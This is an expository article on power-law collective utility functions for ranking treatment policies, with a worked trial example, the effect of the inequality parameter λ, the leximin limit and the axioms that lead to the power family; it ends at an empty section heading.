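# Power-law collective utility functions for choosing treatment policies

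## Treatment policies, potential outcomes and collective utility

A power-law collective utility function is a formula that combines the welfare of everyone in a population into a single number. Economists mostly use such formulas to compare income distributions, but the formulas can also rank treatment policies, the rules by which a hospital, school district or welfare office decides who gets a treatment. The power parameter λ (lambda), the power-law formula's only adjustable number, sets how much extra weight goes to people who end up badly off. At λ = 1 the formula ranks policies by average welfare, and as λ falls it gives more weight to the worst off.

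Applying the formula to treatments combines welfare economics, which supplies the formula, with causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies the effects of treatments. Causal inference has a notation for how each person would fare with and without a treatment. The two fields do not fit together perfectly, because the formula generally needs facts about individuals that no experiment can collect.

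### Treatment policies

A treatment here is anything that someone can give or withhold, such as a drug, a tutoring programme or a place in a public insurance scheme. A treatment policy π gives each person a probability of treatment, π(X), based on their recorded characteristics X, such as age, test results or earlier hospital visits. Two people with the same recorded characteristics get the same probability, even if the treatment would affect them differently.

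If every probability is 0 or 1, as in "treat everyone over 65", the policy is deterministic. Under a randomised policy, a lottery determines whether some people are treated. In 2008, for example, the state of Oregon offered places in Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes, by drawing names at random from a waiting list.

### Potential outcomes and the four types of person

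Judging a treatment policy requires asking how the same people would have fared under a different one. Hernán and Robins (2024), in *Causal Inference*, introduce the idea with a patient called Zeus, who receives a heart transplant on 1 January and dies five days later. Suppose we somehow knew that he would still have been alive on that day without the transplant. Most people would then agree that the transplant caused his death. Another patient, Hera, also receives a transplant and is alive five days later. She would have been alive without it too, so the transplant had no effect on her five-day survival.

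Both stories compare two potential outcomes for one person. Y(0) is what would happen without treatment, and Y(1) is what would happen with it. Each person is either treated or not, so we can observe only one of the two. Without the revelation, nobody could know whether the transplant harmed Zeus or whether he would have died anyway.

When the outcome is simply success or failure, there are four possible pairs, and hence four types of person:

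- People who always succeed do well with or without the treatment.
- People who never succeed do badly either way.
- Helped people succeed only if they get the treatment.
- Harmed people succeed only if they do not.

The names for these groups vary between fields. Epidemiologists often speak of the "immune", the "doomed", the "helped" and the "hurt", according to *Robust Designs for Prospective Randomized Trials Surveying Sensitive Topics* (2021). These terms suit studies that record a bad event, such as death or infection, and in these studies the "immune" are the people who always succeed. Wu and Wang (2026), in *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy*, call the helped share of the population the treatment benefit rate, the harmed share the treatment harm rate, and the remaining share the no-effect rate.

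An average effect can hide the different types of patients. Hernán and Robins list both potential outcomes for the 20 members of Zeus's extended family. Ten would die if everyone had a transplant, and ten would die if nobody did, so the average effect on deaths is zero. Yet the transplant would kill six people and save six others. Of the remaining eight, four would live and four would die with or without it.

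The notation assumes that one person's outcome does not depend on who else gets the treatment. This seems safe enough for a heart transplant, but it is false for a vaccine. A person's risk of infection falls when her neighbours are vaccinated, so there is no single outcome she would have without the vaccine. The notation also assumes that there is only one version of the treatment, so that Zeus's outcome does not depend on which surgeon operates.

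For simplicity, the example below also treats the potential outcomes as fixed, as Hernán and Robins do in the first nine chapters of their book. If the outcomes were random, Zeus might have a 90% chance of dying with the transplant and a 10% chance without it, and his type would depend on chance.

### What a randomised trial reveals

Ordinary records can mislead badly about a treatment's effect. In the family records a researcher might see, seven of the 13 members who received a heart transplant died (54%), as did three of the seven who did not receive one (43%). The transplant looks harmful, although by construction its average effect is zero. The gap would be unsurprising if the people who received hearts were sicker to begin with.

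In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the treatment, so in a large trial the treated and untreated groups, called arms, contain nearly the same mix of types. Hernán and Robins point out that if the research assistants had treated the wrong group by mistake, the conclusions would have been the same. The success rate in the treated arm thus estimates the rate the whole population would have if everybody got the treatment, and the success rate in the untreated arm estimates the rate if nobody did.

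Each of these rates adds up two types, as *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) sets out:

success rate if treated = share who always succeed + share helped

success rate if untreated = share who always succeed + share harmed

Subtracting the second line from the first cancels the share of people who succeed with or without the treatment, so the average effect of the treatment is the share helped minus the share harmed. A treatment that helps 10% and harms nobody has the same average effect as one that helps 40% and harms 30%.

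### The trial example

We will use one example throughout. Suppose that among 100 people, 40 succeed with or without the treatment, 30 fail either way, 20 are helped (they succeed only if treated) and 10 are harmed (they succeed only if untreated), although we could not observe these groups directly. If nobody is treated, the 40 and the 10 succeed, a rate of 50%. If everybody is treated, the 40 and the 20 succeed, a rate of 60%. A trial would estimate these two rates but not the sizes of the four groups, because other group sizes give the same rates. Liang and Wu (2025), in *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning*, note that even a randomised trial generally cannot determine the share harmed.

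Comparing policies also requires a utility function u, which assigns each outcome a number for how good it is. Here a success has utility 4 and a failure has utility 1. The trial has no recorded characteristics that distinguish people, so a policy is a single probability π that applies to all of them.

Under such a policy each person faces a lottery between two potential outcomes. The person's expected utility, written m, is the average over that lottery:

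m = (1 − π) u(Y(0)) + π u(Y(1))

A person's expected utility m is the chance of going untreated times the utility of the untreated outcome, plus the chance π of treatment times the utility of the treated outcome. Suppose success has utility 4 and failure has utility 1. Then m is always 4 for a person who succeeds with or without treatment, and always 1 for a person who never succeeds. As π goes from 0 to 1, m rises from 1 to 4 for a helped person, who succeeds only if treated, and falls from 4 to 1 for a harmed person, who succeeds only if untreated. At π = 1/2, m is (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5 for both.

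| Type | People | m if nobody is treated | m if a random half are treated | m if everybody is treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always succeed | 40 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Never succeed | 30 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Helped | 20 | 1 | 2.5 | 4 |
| Harmed | 10 | 4 | 2.5 | 1 |
| **Average** | 100 | **2.5** | **2.65** | **2.8** |

Treating nobody gives 50 successes and 50 failures, for a total of 50 × 4 + 50 × 1 = 250 and an average of 2.5. Treating everybody gives a total of 60 × 4 + 40 × 1 = 280 and an average of 2.8. The coin flip gives a total of 40 × 4 + 30 × 1 + 20 × 2.5 + 10 × 2.5 = 265 and an average of 2.65. In general the average is 2.5 + 0.3π, so someone who cares only about the average should treat everybody. Ten people do worse as a result, and the average gives their losses the same weight as equal gains to others.

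### The power-law value

A collective utility function combines a list of individual utilities into one index of how well the group is doing. Moulin (1988), in *Social welfare orderings*, observes that two rival traditions in ethics both choose the feasible option with the highest index. Classical utilitarians use the sum of the utilities as the index, while egalitarians use the smallest utility. When the population is the same under every policy, dividing the sum by the number of people does not change how the policies rank, so the average in the table is a utilitarian index.

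The statistician Eli Ben-Michael applies a family of such functions to treatment policies and credits the family to Moulin. Ben-Michael (2025), in *Partial identification via conditional linear programs*, defines the value of a policy as

V^λ(π) = E[ (m^λ − 1) / λ ]

where E stands for the average over the population and m is each person's expected utility under π, as above. To use the formula, work out m for each person, raise it to the power λ, subtract 1, divide by λ, and average the results. The best policy is the one with the highest value.

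In *Cardinal Welfarism*, a chapter of a later textbook, Moulin writes the family in three pieces: the sum of u^p when the power is positive, the sum of log u when it is zero, and minus the sum of u^(−q) when it is negative. The last piece needs the minus sign because u^(−q) gets smaller as a person does better, so without it the formula would favor making people worse off. Ben-Michael's version doesn't need a separate minus sign because it divides by λ, which is negative in that case.

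Subtracting 1 lets the formula extend continuously to λ = 0. Setting λ = 0 directly would mean dividing by zero, so the value there is the limit as λ approaches zero. For small λ, m^λ is close to 1 + λ log m, where log is the natural logarithm, so (m^λ − 1)/λ is close to log m. The value at λ = 0 is therefore the average of log m.

A person with m = 1 contributes 0 for every λ, because 1 to any power is 1. A person with m = 2.5 contributes 1.5 at λ = 1, about 0.92 at λ = 0 and 0.6 at λ = −1. For a person with m = 4, the contributions are 3, about 1.39 and 0.75. At λ = 1, raising m from 1 to 2.5 therefore adds as much as raising it from 2.5 to 4, but at λ = −1 it adds four times as much (0.6 against 0.15). This is why λ = −1 gives more weight to gains for the badly off.

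At λ = 1 each person contributes m − 1, so the value is the average utility minus 1. The three policies in the table score 1.5, 1.65 and 1.8. Subtracting the same constant from each policy's average does not change their ranking.

Utilities have to be positive for this to work. If a failure had utility 0, a person who never succeeds would contribute log 0 at λ = 0 and 1/0 at λ = −1, which are both undefined. The example therefore uses 4 and 1, although 1 and 0 might seem more natural. Changing 4 and 1 to 5 and 2 adds the same amount to everyone's utility, so it cannot change a ranking by averages (λ = 1). But it makes the gap between success and failure proportionally smaller, and this can change which policy ranks first at other values of λ.

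### Comparing one person's utility with another's

Every sum in this section adds one person's utility to another's. That makes sense only if the two numbers lie on a common scale, so that a gain of 3 for a helped person is as large as a loss of 3 for a harmed one. Moulin calls this the central assumption of the approach and grants that it can be more or less convincing. The distance from someone's home to a public facility is an objective fact, and the amount of a vitamin that a person needs to be healthy largely is too, but tastes for cake or art have no common measure.

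The assumption can determine which policy is better. The standard theory of choice under risk leaves the zero point and unit of a person's utility function arbitrary, just as temperature can be measured in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Suppose that for the ten harmed people a success has utility 13 instead of 4, while a failure stays at 1. Each of them would make the same choices between lotteries as before. But the average if nobody gets the treatment is now (40 × 4 + 30 × 1 + 20 × 1 + 10 × 13)/100 = 3.4, while the average if everybody gets it is still 2.8, so treating everybody has gone from the better policy to the worse one. Choosing between the two sets of numbers requires a judgement about how to compare different people's utility scales.

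Ben-Michael's formula uses one function u for everyone, so the same outcome always has the same utility. This is a fairly natural convention for survival or the number of visits to an emergency department. It is harder to defend for outcomes such as reduced pain or regained movement in one hand, which may be worth far more to a violinist than to most people.

Moulin also distinguishes small allocation problems, where utility measures only what is at stake in the decision, from the more ambitious project of measuring a citizen's whole happiness. The trial example is a small problem. Its utilities depend only on whether the treatment succeeded, not on income, family or general health. A wealthy patient whose treatment fails has utility 1 and counts as badly off, while a destitute patient whose treatment succeeds has utility 4.

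## What the power parameter does to the choice of policy

Treating more people in the trial example helps some and harms others. The power parameter λ sets the rate at which one person's gain can make up for another's loss. To find that rate, suppose that a person's expected utility m rises by a tiny amount. Her contribution to the power-law value is (m^λ − 1)/λ, and differentiating this with respect to m gives

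weight on a small gain = m^(λ−1)

A gain of 0.01 adds about 0.01 × m^(λ−1) to a person's contribution. At λ = 1 the exponent is zero, so the weight m^(λ−1) is 1 for everybody. Below λ = 1 the weight falls as m rises, so a gain counts for less if the person is already well off.

The lowest and highest utilities in the trial example are 1 and 4. The weight at utility 1 is always 1, so only the weight at utility 4 changes with λ.

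| λ | Weight at utility 1 | Weight at utility 4 | How many times more a small gain counts at 1 than at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/4 | 4 |
| −1 | 1 | 1/16 | 16 |
| −2 | 1 | 1/64 | 64 |

The last column shows how gains to one person trade off against losses to another. At λ = −1, a gain of 0.01 for someone at utility 1 makes up for a loss of up to about 0.16 for someone at utility 4. This ratio holds only for small changes, because a person's weight drops as her utility rises.

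The relative weight of two people's small gains depends only on the ratio of their utilities. When λ = −1, a small gain counts 16 times as much for someone at 2 as for someone at 8, and the same holds for someone at 1 and someone at 4. In general, if one person has k times the utility of another, a small gain for the worse-off person counts k^(1−λ) times as much. *Distribution Aggregation via Continuous Thiele's Rules* (Wagner and Meir, 2024) calls the exponent 1 − λ the inequality aversion of the formula. Economists usually write it as ε, so ε = 2 corresponds to λ = −1.

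### Values of λ above 1, at 0 and below 0

When λ is above 1, the function gives extra weight to people who are already well off. Moulin shows this with the sum of squares (λ = 2). Because u₁² + u₂² is less than (u₁ + u₂)² + 0², taking all the utility from one person and giving it to the other counts as an improvement. Ben-Michael calls such values of λ inequality-seeking. In the trial example, giving everyone a 22% chance of treatment ranks below treating nobody at λ = 2, although it raises average utility. The lottery moves the utilities of people whom treatment would help or harm towards the middle, which lowers the sum of squares.

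At λ = 0 the weight is 1/m, so equal percentage gains count equally. For example, a rise from 1 to 1.01 adds as much as a rise from 4 to 4.04. The value is then the average of log m, which is the logarithm of the geometric mean of the utilities.

The weights also show why the formula passes smoothly through λ = 0. The contribution (m^λ − 1)/λ is the area under the curve t^(λ−1) between t = 1 and t = m. This area changes smoothly with λ. At λ = 0 the curve is 1/t, and the area under it is log m. Subtracting 1 makes every area start at t = 1. Without the subtraction, a person at utility 4 would contribute about 101 at λ = 0.01 and about −99 at λ = −0.01, instead of 1.396 and 1.377, which are on either side of log 4 = 1.386.

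Negative values of λ give even more weight to people with low utility. At λ = −1 the formula depends on the average of 1/m, which grows quickly when anyone's utility m is very low.

### The equally distributed equivalent

The power-law value V is hard to interpret on its own because its units depend on λ. In the trial example, treating everybody has a value of 1.8 at λ = 1, in units of utility, and 0.45 at λ = −1, in units of one divided by utility. It therefore makes no sense to say that the policy is four times better by the first standard.

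To put them on one scale, imagine that everybody had the same utility e. Each person would contribute (e^λ − 1)/λ, so this would also be the population's average. Setting it equal to V and solving for e gives

e = (1 + λV)^(1/λ)

or e = exp(V) at λ = 0. This number is the equally distributed equivalent: the utility which, if everyone had it, would be as good as the actual distribution. Bosmans (2005), in *Comparing Degrees of Inequality Aversion*, defines it for incomes and traces it to work by Atkinson and Kolm around 1970. A higher V always means a higher e at the same λ, so converting the values never changes the ranking of policies.

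| λ | V: treat nobody | V: treat a random half | V: treat everybody | e: treat nobody | e: treat a random half | e: treat everybody |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.65 | 1.80 | 2.50 | 2.65 | 2.80 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 2.00 | 2.29 | 2.30 |
| −1 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 1.60 | 1.92 | 1.82 |
| −10 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 1.07 | 1.13 | 1.10 |

Treating everybody gives an average utility of 2.80. At λ = −1, a population in which everyone had 1.82 would be just as good, so someone who accepts λ = −1 would sacrifice up to 0.98 of average utility for complete equality. The raw values, by contrast, shrink towards zero under every policy as λ falls.

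Comparing regret across values of λ can mislead because λ changes the scale on which utility is measured. Ben-Michael estimates an upper bound on the regret of Oregon's Medicaid lottery. Regret here is the gap between the lottery's value and that of a policy chosen with knowledge of both potential outcomes for each person. The bound gets smaller as λ goes from 1 to −1, and he takes this to mean that randomising carries less potential regret when the formula is more averse to inequality. But his utility is 10 minus the number of emergency visits, and the people in his data averaged only 0.4 visits, so most utilities are near 10. A fall from 10 to 9 counts as a loss of 1 at λ = 1, about 0.11 at λ = 0 and about 0.01 at λ = −1. The bound would therefore shrink a great deal even if the visits at stake were the same. Converting each value to its equally distributed equivalent before subtracting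 would remove this effect.

*Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2026) also applies this conversion to α-fairness, an engineering name for the power family, because the family meets its definition of a welfare measure only after such a normalisation. The paper calls the result the certainty equivalent, a term from the theory of risk.

Economists also use the equally distributed equivalent to define "more averse to inequality". One way of ranking distributions is at least as averse as another if its equivalent is no higher for any distribution. By this definition, a lower λ always means more aversion.

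Bosmans argues that the test is too crude because it only compares a distribution with perfect equality. Compare three people with utilities 1, 5 and 5 to three people with utilities 1.1, 2 and 10. In the first group, the worst-off person has a larger share of the total (9% against 8%), and so do the worst-off two together (55% against 24%). The first group is therefore more equal by the Lorenz criterion, economists' usual standard. The formula ranks it higher at λ = 0, where the products of the utilities are 25 and 22. But at λ = −3 the second group ranks higher, because its worst-off person has 1.1 instead of 1. Bosmans shows that such a reversal exists for any two values of the parameter. It is therefore safer to read a low λ as priority for the worst off than as a general dislike of inequality.

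### The best treatment probability in the trial example

When everyone's type is known, finding the best policy in the trial example takes a little calculus. The treatment probability π changes m only for the 20 helped people, who have m = 1 + 3π, and the 10 harmed people, who have m = 4 − 3π. Raising π slightly therefore changes the value at the rate

0.2 × 3 × (1 + 3π)^(λ−1) − 0.1 × 3 × (4 − 3π)^(λ−1)

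The first term is the weighted gain to the helped people and the second is the weighted loss to the harmed people. There are twice as many helped people, but as π rises they become better off and their weight falls, while the weight of the harmed people grows. For λ below 1, the best policy is where the two terms balance, if they do so before π reaches 1. Setting the rate to zero and rearranging gives

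(1 + 3π) / (4 − 3π) = 2^(1/(1−λ))

The left side is the expected utility of a helped person divided by that of a harmed person. If r is the right side, then π = (4r − 1)/(3(1 + r)). When λ = 0, r is 2 and π is 7/9, or about 0.78.

| λ | Best π | m of helped people | m of harmed people | Expected successes per 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 or more | 1 | 4 | 1 | 60 |
| 1/4 | 0.86 | 3.58 | 1.42 | 58.6 |
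| 0 | 0.78 | 3.33 | 1.67 | 57.8 |
| −1 | 0.64 | 2.93 | 2.07 | 56.4 |
| −3 | 0.57 | 2.72 | 2.28 | 55.7 |
| −10 | 0.53 | 2.58 | 2.42 | 55.3 |
| towards −∞ | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 55 |

If everybody gets the treatment, the people it helps have utility 4 and the people it harms have utility 1. Lowering π slightly hurts 20 people at utility 4 and benefits 10 people at utility 1, so it is worthwhile only if a gain at 1 counts more than twice as much as a loss at 4. The ratio of these weights is 4^(1−λ), which exceeds 2 only when λ < 1/2. This is why the best policy switches at λ = 1/2, and why someone who cares moderately about the badly off should still treat everybody here.

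The choice of policy differs between λ = 1 and λ = −10 only because lotteries are allowed. If the only options were treating everybody and treating nobody, treating everybody would win at every λ, since 60 people rather than 50 would have utility 4 and the rest would have utility 1. A lottery spreads the risk of harm more evenly but produces up to five fewer successes per 100 people.

The ratio 2^(1/(1−λ)) comes from the 20 helped and 10 harmed people, and the same form appears in Wagner and Meir's study of how to divide a public budget when citizens disagree. In their simplest case, each of two groups wants the whole budget spent on its own project, and the ratio of the two shares is the ratio of the groups' sizes raised to the power 1/(1−λ). With 80 citizens against 20, the larger group's project gets everything at λ = 1, 94% at λ = 1/2, 80% at λ = 0 and 67% at λ = −1. As λ falls further,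 the split approaches half and half. Wagner and Meir regard λ = 0, where each project's share is proportional to its group's size, as the balance point between utilitarian and egalitarian rules.

### The egalitarian limit

As λ goes to minus infinity, the equally distributed equivalent approaches the lowest utility in the population. The proof is short. Let q = −λ, which is positive and grows as λ falls, so that

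e = (average of m^(−q))^(−1/q)

Write m_min for the lowest expected utility under the policy, and s for the share of people who have it. Nobody's m^(−q) is larger than m_min^(−q), so the average cannot be larger either. The people at the bottom add s × m_min^(−q) to the average by themselves, and everyone else adds something positive. The average therefore lies between s × m_min^(−q) and m_min^(−q). Raising all three quantities to the power −1/q, which is negative, reverses their order:

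m_min ≤ e ≤ s^(−1/q) × m_min

As q grows, s^(−1/q) tends to 1, which squeezes e down to m_min.

So a policy with a higher lowest utility than another has a higher value at every sufficiently negative λ. In this sense, the egalitarian rule, which maximizes the lowest individual utility, is the end point of the family. How negative λ has to be depends on s. If everybody gets the treatment in the trial example, 40% of people are at utility 1, and the upper limit on e is 1.10 at λ = −10. If only one person in 100 were at utility 1, the upper limit would be 1.58 at λ = −10 and 1.05 at λ = −100.

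Arrow (1973), in *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice*, used this limit in an argument with the philosopher John Rawls. Rawls held that inequalities are just only if they improve the position of the least well off, and he presented this "maximin" principle as a rival to maximising average utility. Both imagined people choosing rules for society without knowing who they would be. Arrow pointed out that a person with an equal chance of being anyone would choose by expected utility, and that her utility function already includes her aversion to risk. If the function is −U^(−a), where a = −λ, then raising a makes her more averse to risk, and in the limit she considers only the worst position. Maximin is therefore a limiting case of average utilitarianism.

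Arrow did not find the limit attractive. He noted that under maximin any benefit to the worst-off person, however small, outweighs any loss to people who are better off, provided the loss does not push them below her. Maximin would apparently require a medical procedure that kept some people barely alive, with little satisfaction, even if it were so expensive that it reduced everyone else to poverty. Rawls replied that such cases would not arise in practice, since in a real society the fortunes of the better off and the worst off rise together. Arrow doubted this, and added that if it were true, maximin and the sum of utilities would lead to the same policies anyway.

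### Ties at the bottom and leximin

Maximin has a different problem in the trial example. The 30 people who never succeed have utility 1 under every policy, so the lowest utility is always 1, and the plain egalitarian rule ranks treating everybody, treating nobody and every lottery in between equally. It would do so even if the ten harmed people were instead people who always succeed, so that the treatment helped 20 people and harmed nobody.

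The standard fix is leximin, the egalitarian rule with ties broken by the next-lowest utility. To compare two policies, leximin sorts the utilities under each from lowest to highest and chooses the policy with the higher utility at the first position where the two lists differ.

In the trial example, the lowest 30 utilities are 1 under every policy, so leximin compares policies by the 31st lowest. If π is below 0.5, this is the utility of a helped person, 1 + 3π. If π is above 0.5, it is the utility of a harmed person, 4 − 3π. Both are 2.5 at π = 0.5, and any other probability leaves one of them lower. At π = 0.6, for instance, harmed people have a utility of 2.2. Leximin therefore selects π = 0.5, which is a coin flip.

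The best probabilities for finite λ also approach 0.5, because r = 2^(1/(1−λ)) tends to 1. The tie at the bottom doesn't prevent this, because at any finite λ the 30 people who never succeed contribute the same amount under every policy. They cancel out of the comparison, so the choice depends only on the people whom the treatment affects.

Bosmans credits Hammond (1975), in *A note on extreme inequality aversion*, with showing that leximin is the limit of the power family as λ goes to minus infinity. In Moulin's exact version, if one list of utilities scores at least as high as another at every sufficiently negative λ, leximin also ranks it at least as high. Leximin orders lists of utilities, but no collective utility function can represent it by giving each list a single number.

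Moulin gives an example similar to that of the 30 people who never succeed. A city must place something nobody wants nearby, such as a toxic waste site, and each resident's utility is her distance from it. If people live everywhere in the city, somebody lives next to the site wherever it goes, so the lowest utility is always zero and the plain egalitarian rule ranks all locations equally. Leximin selects the location where the fewest people live.

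A drawback of leximin's priority to the worst off is that it ignores how many people the treatment helps or harms. Suppose that the treatment helped 11 people and harmed only one, which gives the same success rates of 50% and 60%. At λ = −1, the best probability of treatment would be 0.95. Leximin would still select 0.5, and would do so even if the treatment helped a million people and harmed one. These numbers affect the choice at every finite λ below 1, but not in the limit, which is leximin.

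### Utilities of zero

The power-law value needs positive utilities. If failure had utility 0 and success had utility 3, the 30 people who never succeed would make the value minus infinity for every policy at λ = 0 or below, so the formula could not rank the policies. The equally distributed equivalent would be zero in every case, just as a product is zero if any of its factors is zero.

For λ between 0 and 1, the function is finite at zero utility, but its slope there is still infinite. It therefore gives unlimited weight, per unit of gain, to the first small chance of success for someone who has none. At λ = 1/2, the best probability is 0.8 with utilities 3 and 0, but 1 with utilities 4 and 1.

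Leaving out the people who never succeed would solve the problem in the trial example, since the treatment cannot affect them, but in practice nobody knows who they are. Adding a constant to everyone's utility also makes the formula work, but a larger constant gives lower priority to people who fail, which changes the answer. At λ = 0, the best probability of treatment is 0.78 with utilities 4 and 1, 0.89 with 5 and 2, and 1 with 6 and 3.

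Moulin meets the same difficulty when he looks for the best place for a facility that everyone wants nearby. The natural utility is minus the distance from home, which is never positive, so the product of utilities makes no sense unless the zero is moved. He describes two reasonable ways to move it, setting everyone's zero at a distance equal to the length of the city or setting each person's zero at the farthest the facility could be from her home. The choice greatly changes the best location at λ = 0 but doesn't affect the utilitarian location, which is the median resident's home.

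Ben-Michael's study of Oregon has a similar feature. He caps the number of emergency visits at 10 and defines utility as 10 minus visits, so a person who would make ten or more visits with or without Medicaid has a utility of zero under every policy. At λ = 0 or below, the formula has no finite value for that person. Using 11 minus visits would fix this but would also change the weights. At λ = −1, a small gain for someone with nine visits counts 100 times as much as the same gain for someone with none under his definition. With 11 minus visits, it counts about 30 times as much.

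## Axioms that lead to the power family

Many formulas favour the badly off. Some add up an exponential function of each person's utility, and others weight people by their rank from worst off to best off. Economists defend the power family, which uses powers and logarithms, by listing conditions that a reasonable ranking should meet, called axioms, and proving that only this family meets them all.

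The axioms concern how to rank lists of utilities, u = (u₁, ..., uₙ), with one positive number per person. For a treatment policy, these numbers are people's expected utilities m. The notation u ≽ v means that u is at least as good as v, u ≻ v means that u is better, and u ~ v means that the two are equally good. The ranking must be able to compare any two lists, and if u ≽ v and v ≽ w, then u ≽ w must also hold.

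### Six conditions on the ranking

Anonymity means that it does not matter who has which utility, so u ~ v whenever v contains the same numbers as u in a different order. Scoring two people by 2u₁ + u₂ breaks this condition because (4, 1) gets a score of 9 and (1, 4) gets a score of 6.

Under the Pareto condition, a change is an improvement if somebody gains and nobody loses: u ≻ v if uᵢ ≥ vᵢ for everyone and uᵢ > vᵢ for someone. A rule that only minimizes the gap between two people violates this condition by preferring (2, 2) to (3, 8). Plain maximin also violates it by ranking (1, 4) and (1, 2) equally.

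Continuity rules out sudden jumps in the ranking. For every list u, the set of lists v with v ≽ u and the set with u ≽ v must both contain their limits. Leximin breaks this condition. The lists (1.1, 2), (1.01, 2), (1.001, 2) and so on are all better than (1, 4) because their lowest utility is above 1, but their limit (1, 2) is worse than (1, 4). Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999) prove in *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice* that continuity and the Pareto condition together guarantee that every list has an equally distributed equivalent. Under leximin, (1, 4) has none, because (1, 1) is worse and (e, e) is better for any e above 1.

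Independence of unconcerned people means that someone who has the same utility under both options cannot affect the choice between them. If person j has utility a in both u and v, changing a to b in both lists must leave their order the same:

(u with uⱼ = a) ≽ (v with vⱼ = a) exactly when (u with uⱼ = b) ≽ (v with vⱼ = b)

A rule that weights people by rank breaks this condition. Suppose the score for three people is 5 times the lowest utility plus 3 times the middle one plus the highest. One option gives Ann 3 and Bob 7, and the other gives Ann 4 and Bob 5. If Carl has 1 either way, the scores are 21 and 22, so the option better for Ann wins. If Carl has 10 either way, the scores are 46 and 45, so the option better for Bob wins.

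Independence of the common scale means that the unit of utility does not affect the ranking, so u ≽ v exactly when cu ≽ cv for every positive number c. Ranking by the sum of −e^(−u) over people violates this axiom. If utility is the time a person has left to live, in decades, then (2, 2) scores −0.27 and ranks above (1, 4), which scores −0.39. In centuries, the same utilities are (0.2, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.4), which score −1.64 and −1.58, so the order reverses.

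The Pigou-Dalton transfer principle concerns transfers from a better-off person to a worse-off one. Suppose u₁ < u₂, and a transfer changes these utilities to u₁′ and u₂′, which have the same total and both lie between the old ones. If nobody else's utility changes, the principle requires that u′ ≽ u. The sum of squares (λ = 2) violates the principle because it ranks (2, 6) above (4, 4). The principle does not apply when the totals differ, so the sum of utilities can favour (101, 0) over (50, 50) without violating it, as Endriss (2010) points out in *Lecture Notes on Fair Division*.

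### From independence to a sum

With at least three people, a ranking meets the first four conditions (anonymity, Pareto, continuity and independence of unconcerned people) exactly when it ranks lists by a sum

g(u₁) + g(u₂) + ... + g(uₙ)

for some continuous, increasing function g. The proof by Blackorby and colleagues combines two older theorems. Debreu's theorem of 1954 turns a continuous ranking into a continuous function f that gives each list a score. The Pareto condition makes f increasing, and anonymity makes it symmetric. Independence means that we can rank the utilities of any subgroup without knowing anyone else's, and Gorman's theorem of 1968 shows that f must then be an increasing function of a sum. Applying an increasing function to every score does not change the order, so only the sum matters.

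If the ranking comes from a sum of g over people's utilities, we can construct g by trading one person's utility against another's. We set g(1) = 0 and g(2) = 1, then find the utility t for which (1, t) ~ (2, 2), so g(t) = 2. Next, we find t′ for which (1, t′) ~ (2, t), so g(t′) = 3. If the rule multiplies utilities (λ = 0), then 1, 2, t, t′ are 1, 2, 4, 8. Each doubling adds 1 to g, so g is a logarithm. If the rule adds utilities (λ = 1), they are 1, 2, 3, 4.

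For g to exist, (t, t) and (2, t′) must tie, because g(t) + g(t) = 4 and g(2) + g(t′) = 4. With only two people, they may not. For example, suppose a rule scores two people by 3 times the lower utility plus the higher. Then t = 5, because (2, 2) and (1, 5) both score 8, and t′ = 8, because (2, 5) and (1, 8) both score 11. But (5, 5) scores 20 and (2, 8) scores 14, so no function g fits this rule.

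With two people, independence adds nothing, because if one of them is unconcerned, the Pareto condition already settles the comparison. A third person makes independence restrictive. Under the two-person rule, 5 and 1 are as good as 2 and 2, so (5, 5, 1) ~ (5, 2, 2). Likewise, 5 and 2 are as good as 8 and 1, so (5, 2, 2) ~ (8, 1, 2), which by anonymity is as good as (2, 8, 1). So (5, 5, 1) ~ (2, 8, 1), and since the third person has 1 in both lists, independence implies that (5, 5) and (2, 8) tie whatever she has. The two-person rule does not tie them, so it has no extension to three people that keeps independence.

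### From a common scale to a power

Suppose that raising one person's utility from a to b adds as much to g as raising another's from c to d. Then (b, c) ~ (a, d). By independence of the common scale, the two lists still tie if we multiply every utility by k, so the steps from ka to kb and from kc to kd also add equal amounts. Because rescaling turns equal steps of g into equal steps, the new values of g must be a straight-line function of the old ones:

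g(ku) = A(k) + B(k) g(u)

with B(k) positive. Adding a constant to g changes no ranking, so let g(1) = 0. Setting u = 1 then shows that A(k) = g(k), which gives

g(ku) = g(k) + B(k) g(u)

Swapping k and u does not change ku. The right-hand side must therefore stay the same too, and after rearranging,

g(u) (B(k) − 1) = g(k) (B(u) − 1)

If B is always 1, then g(ku) = g(k) + g(u), and the only continuous increasing functions with this property are multiples of the logarithm. Otherwise the last equation makes B(u) − 1 a fixed multiple of g(u), so g(u) = (B(u) − 1)/s for some constant s. Substituting this into the equation for g(ku) gives B(ku) = B(k)B(u), whose continuous solutions are the powers B(u) = u^λ. For g to be increasing, s must have the same sign as λ. Multiplying g by a positive number changes no ranking either, so we can set s = λ:

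g(u) = (u^λ − 1)/λ

This is each person's contribution to the power-law value. Cousins (2021), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning*, calls the result the Debreu-Gorman theorem and adds two conditions. Multiplying everyone's utility by a number must multiply the score by the same number, and a population in which everyone has utility 1 must score 1. For each λ, only the equally distributed equivalent also meets these conditions.

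The Pigou-Dalton principle then requires λ ≤ 1. A small transfer of utility from a better-off person to a worse-off one changes the total in proportion to the difference between their weights, where a person with utility u has weight u^(λ−1). If λ > 1, the better-off person has the larger weight, so the transfer lowers the total. Values of λ above 1 meet all the other conditions.

When λ is below 1, the power family can still rank a less equal list higher. *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) compares models that predict salaries. One gives each of five people a benefit of 0.8, and another gives them 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1 and 1.3. A rule based only on inequality ranks the first model higher, even though four people would do better under the second and the fifth would lose less than 3%. The power family ranks the second model higher for every λ above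 about −64.

### Exponential functions

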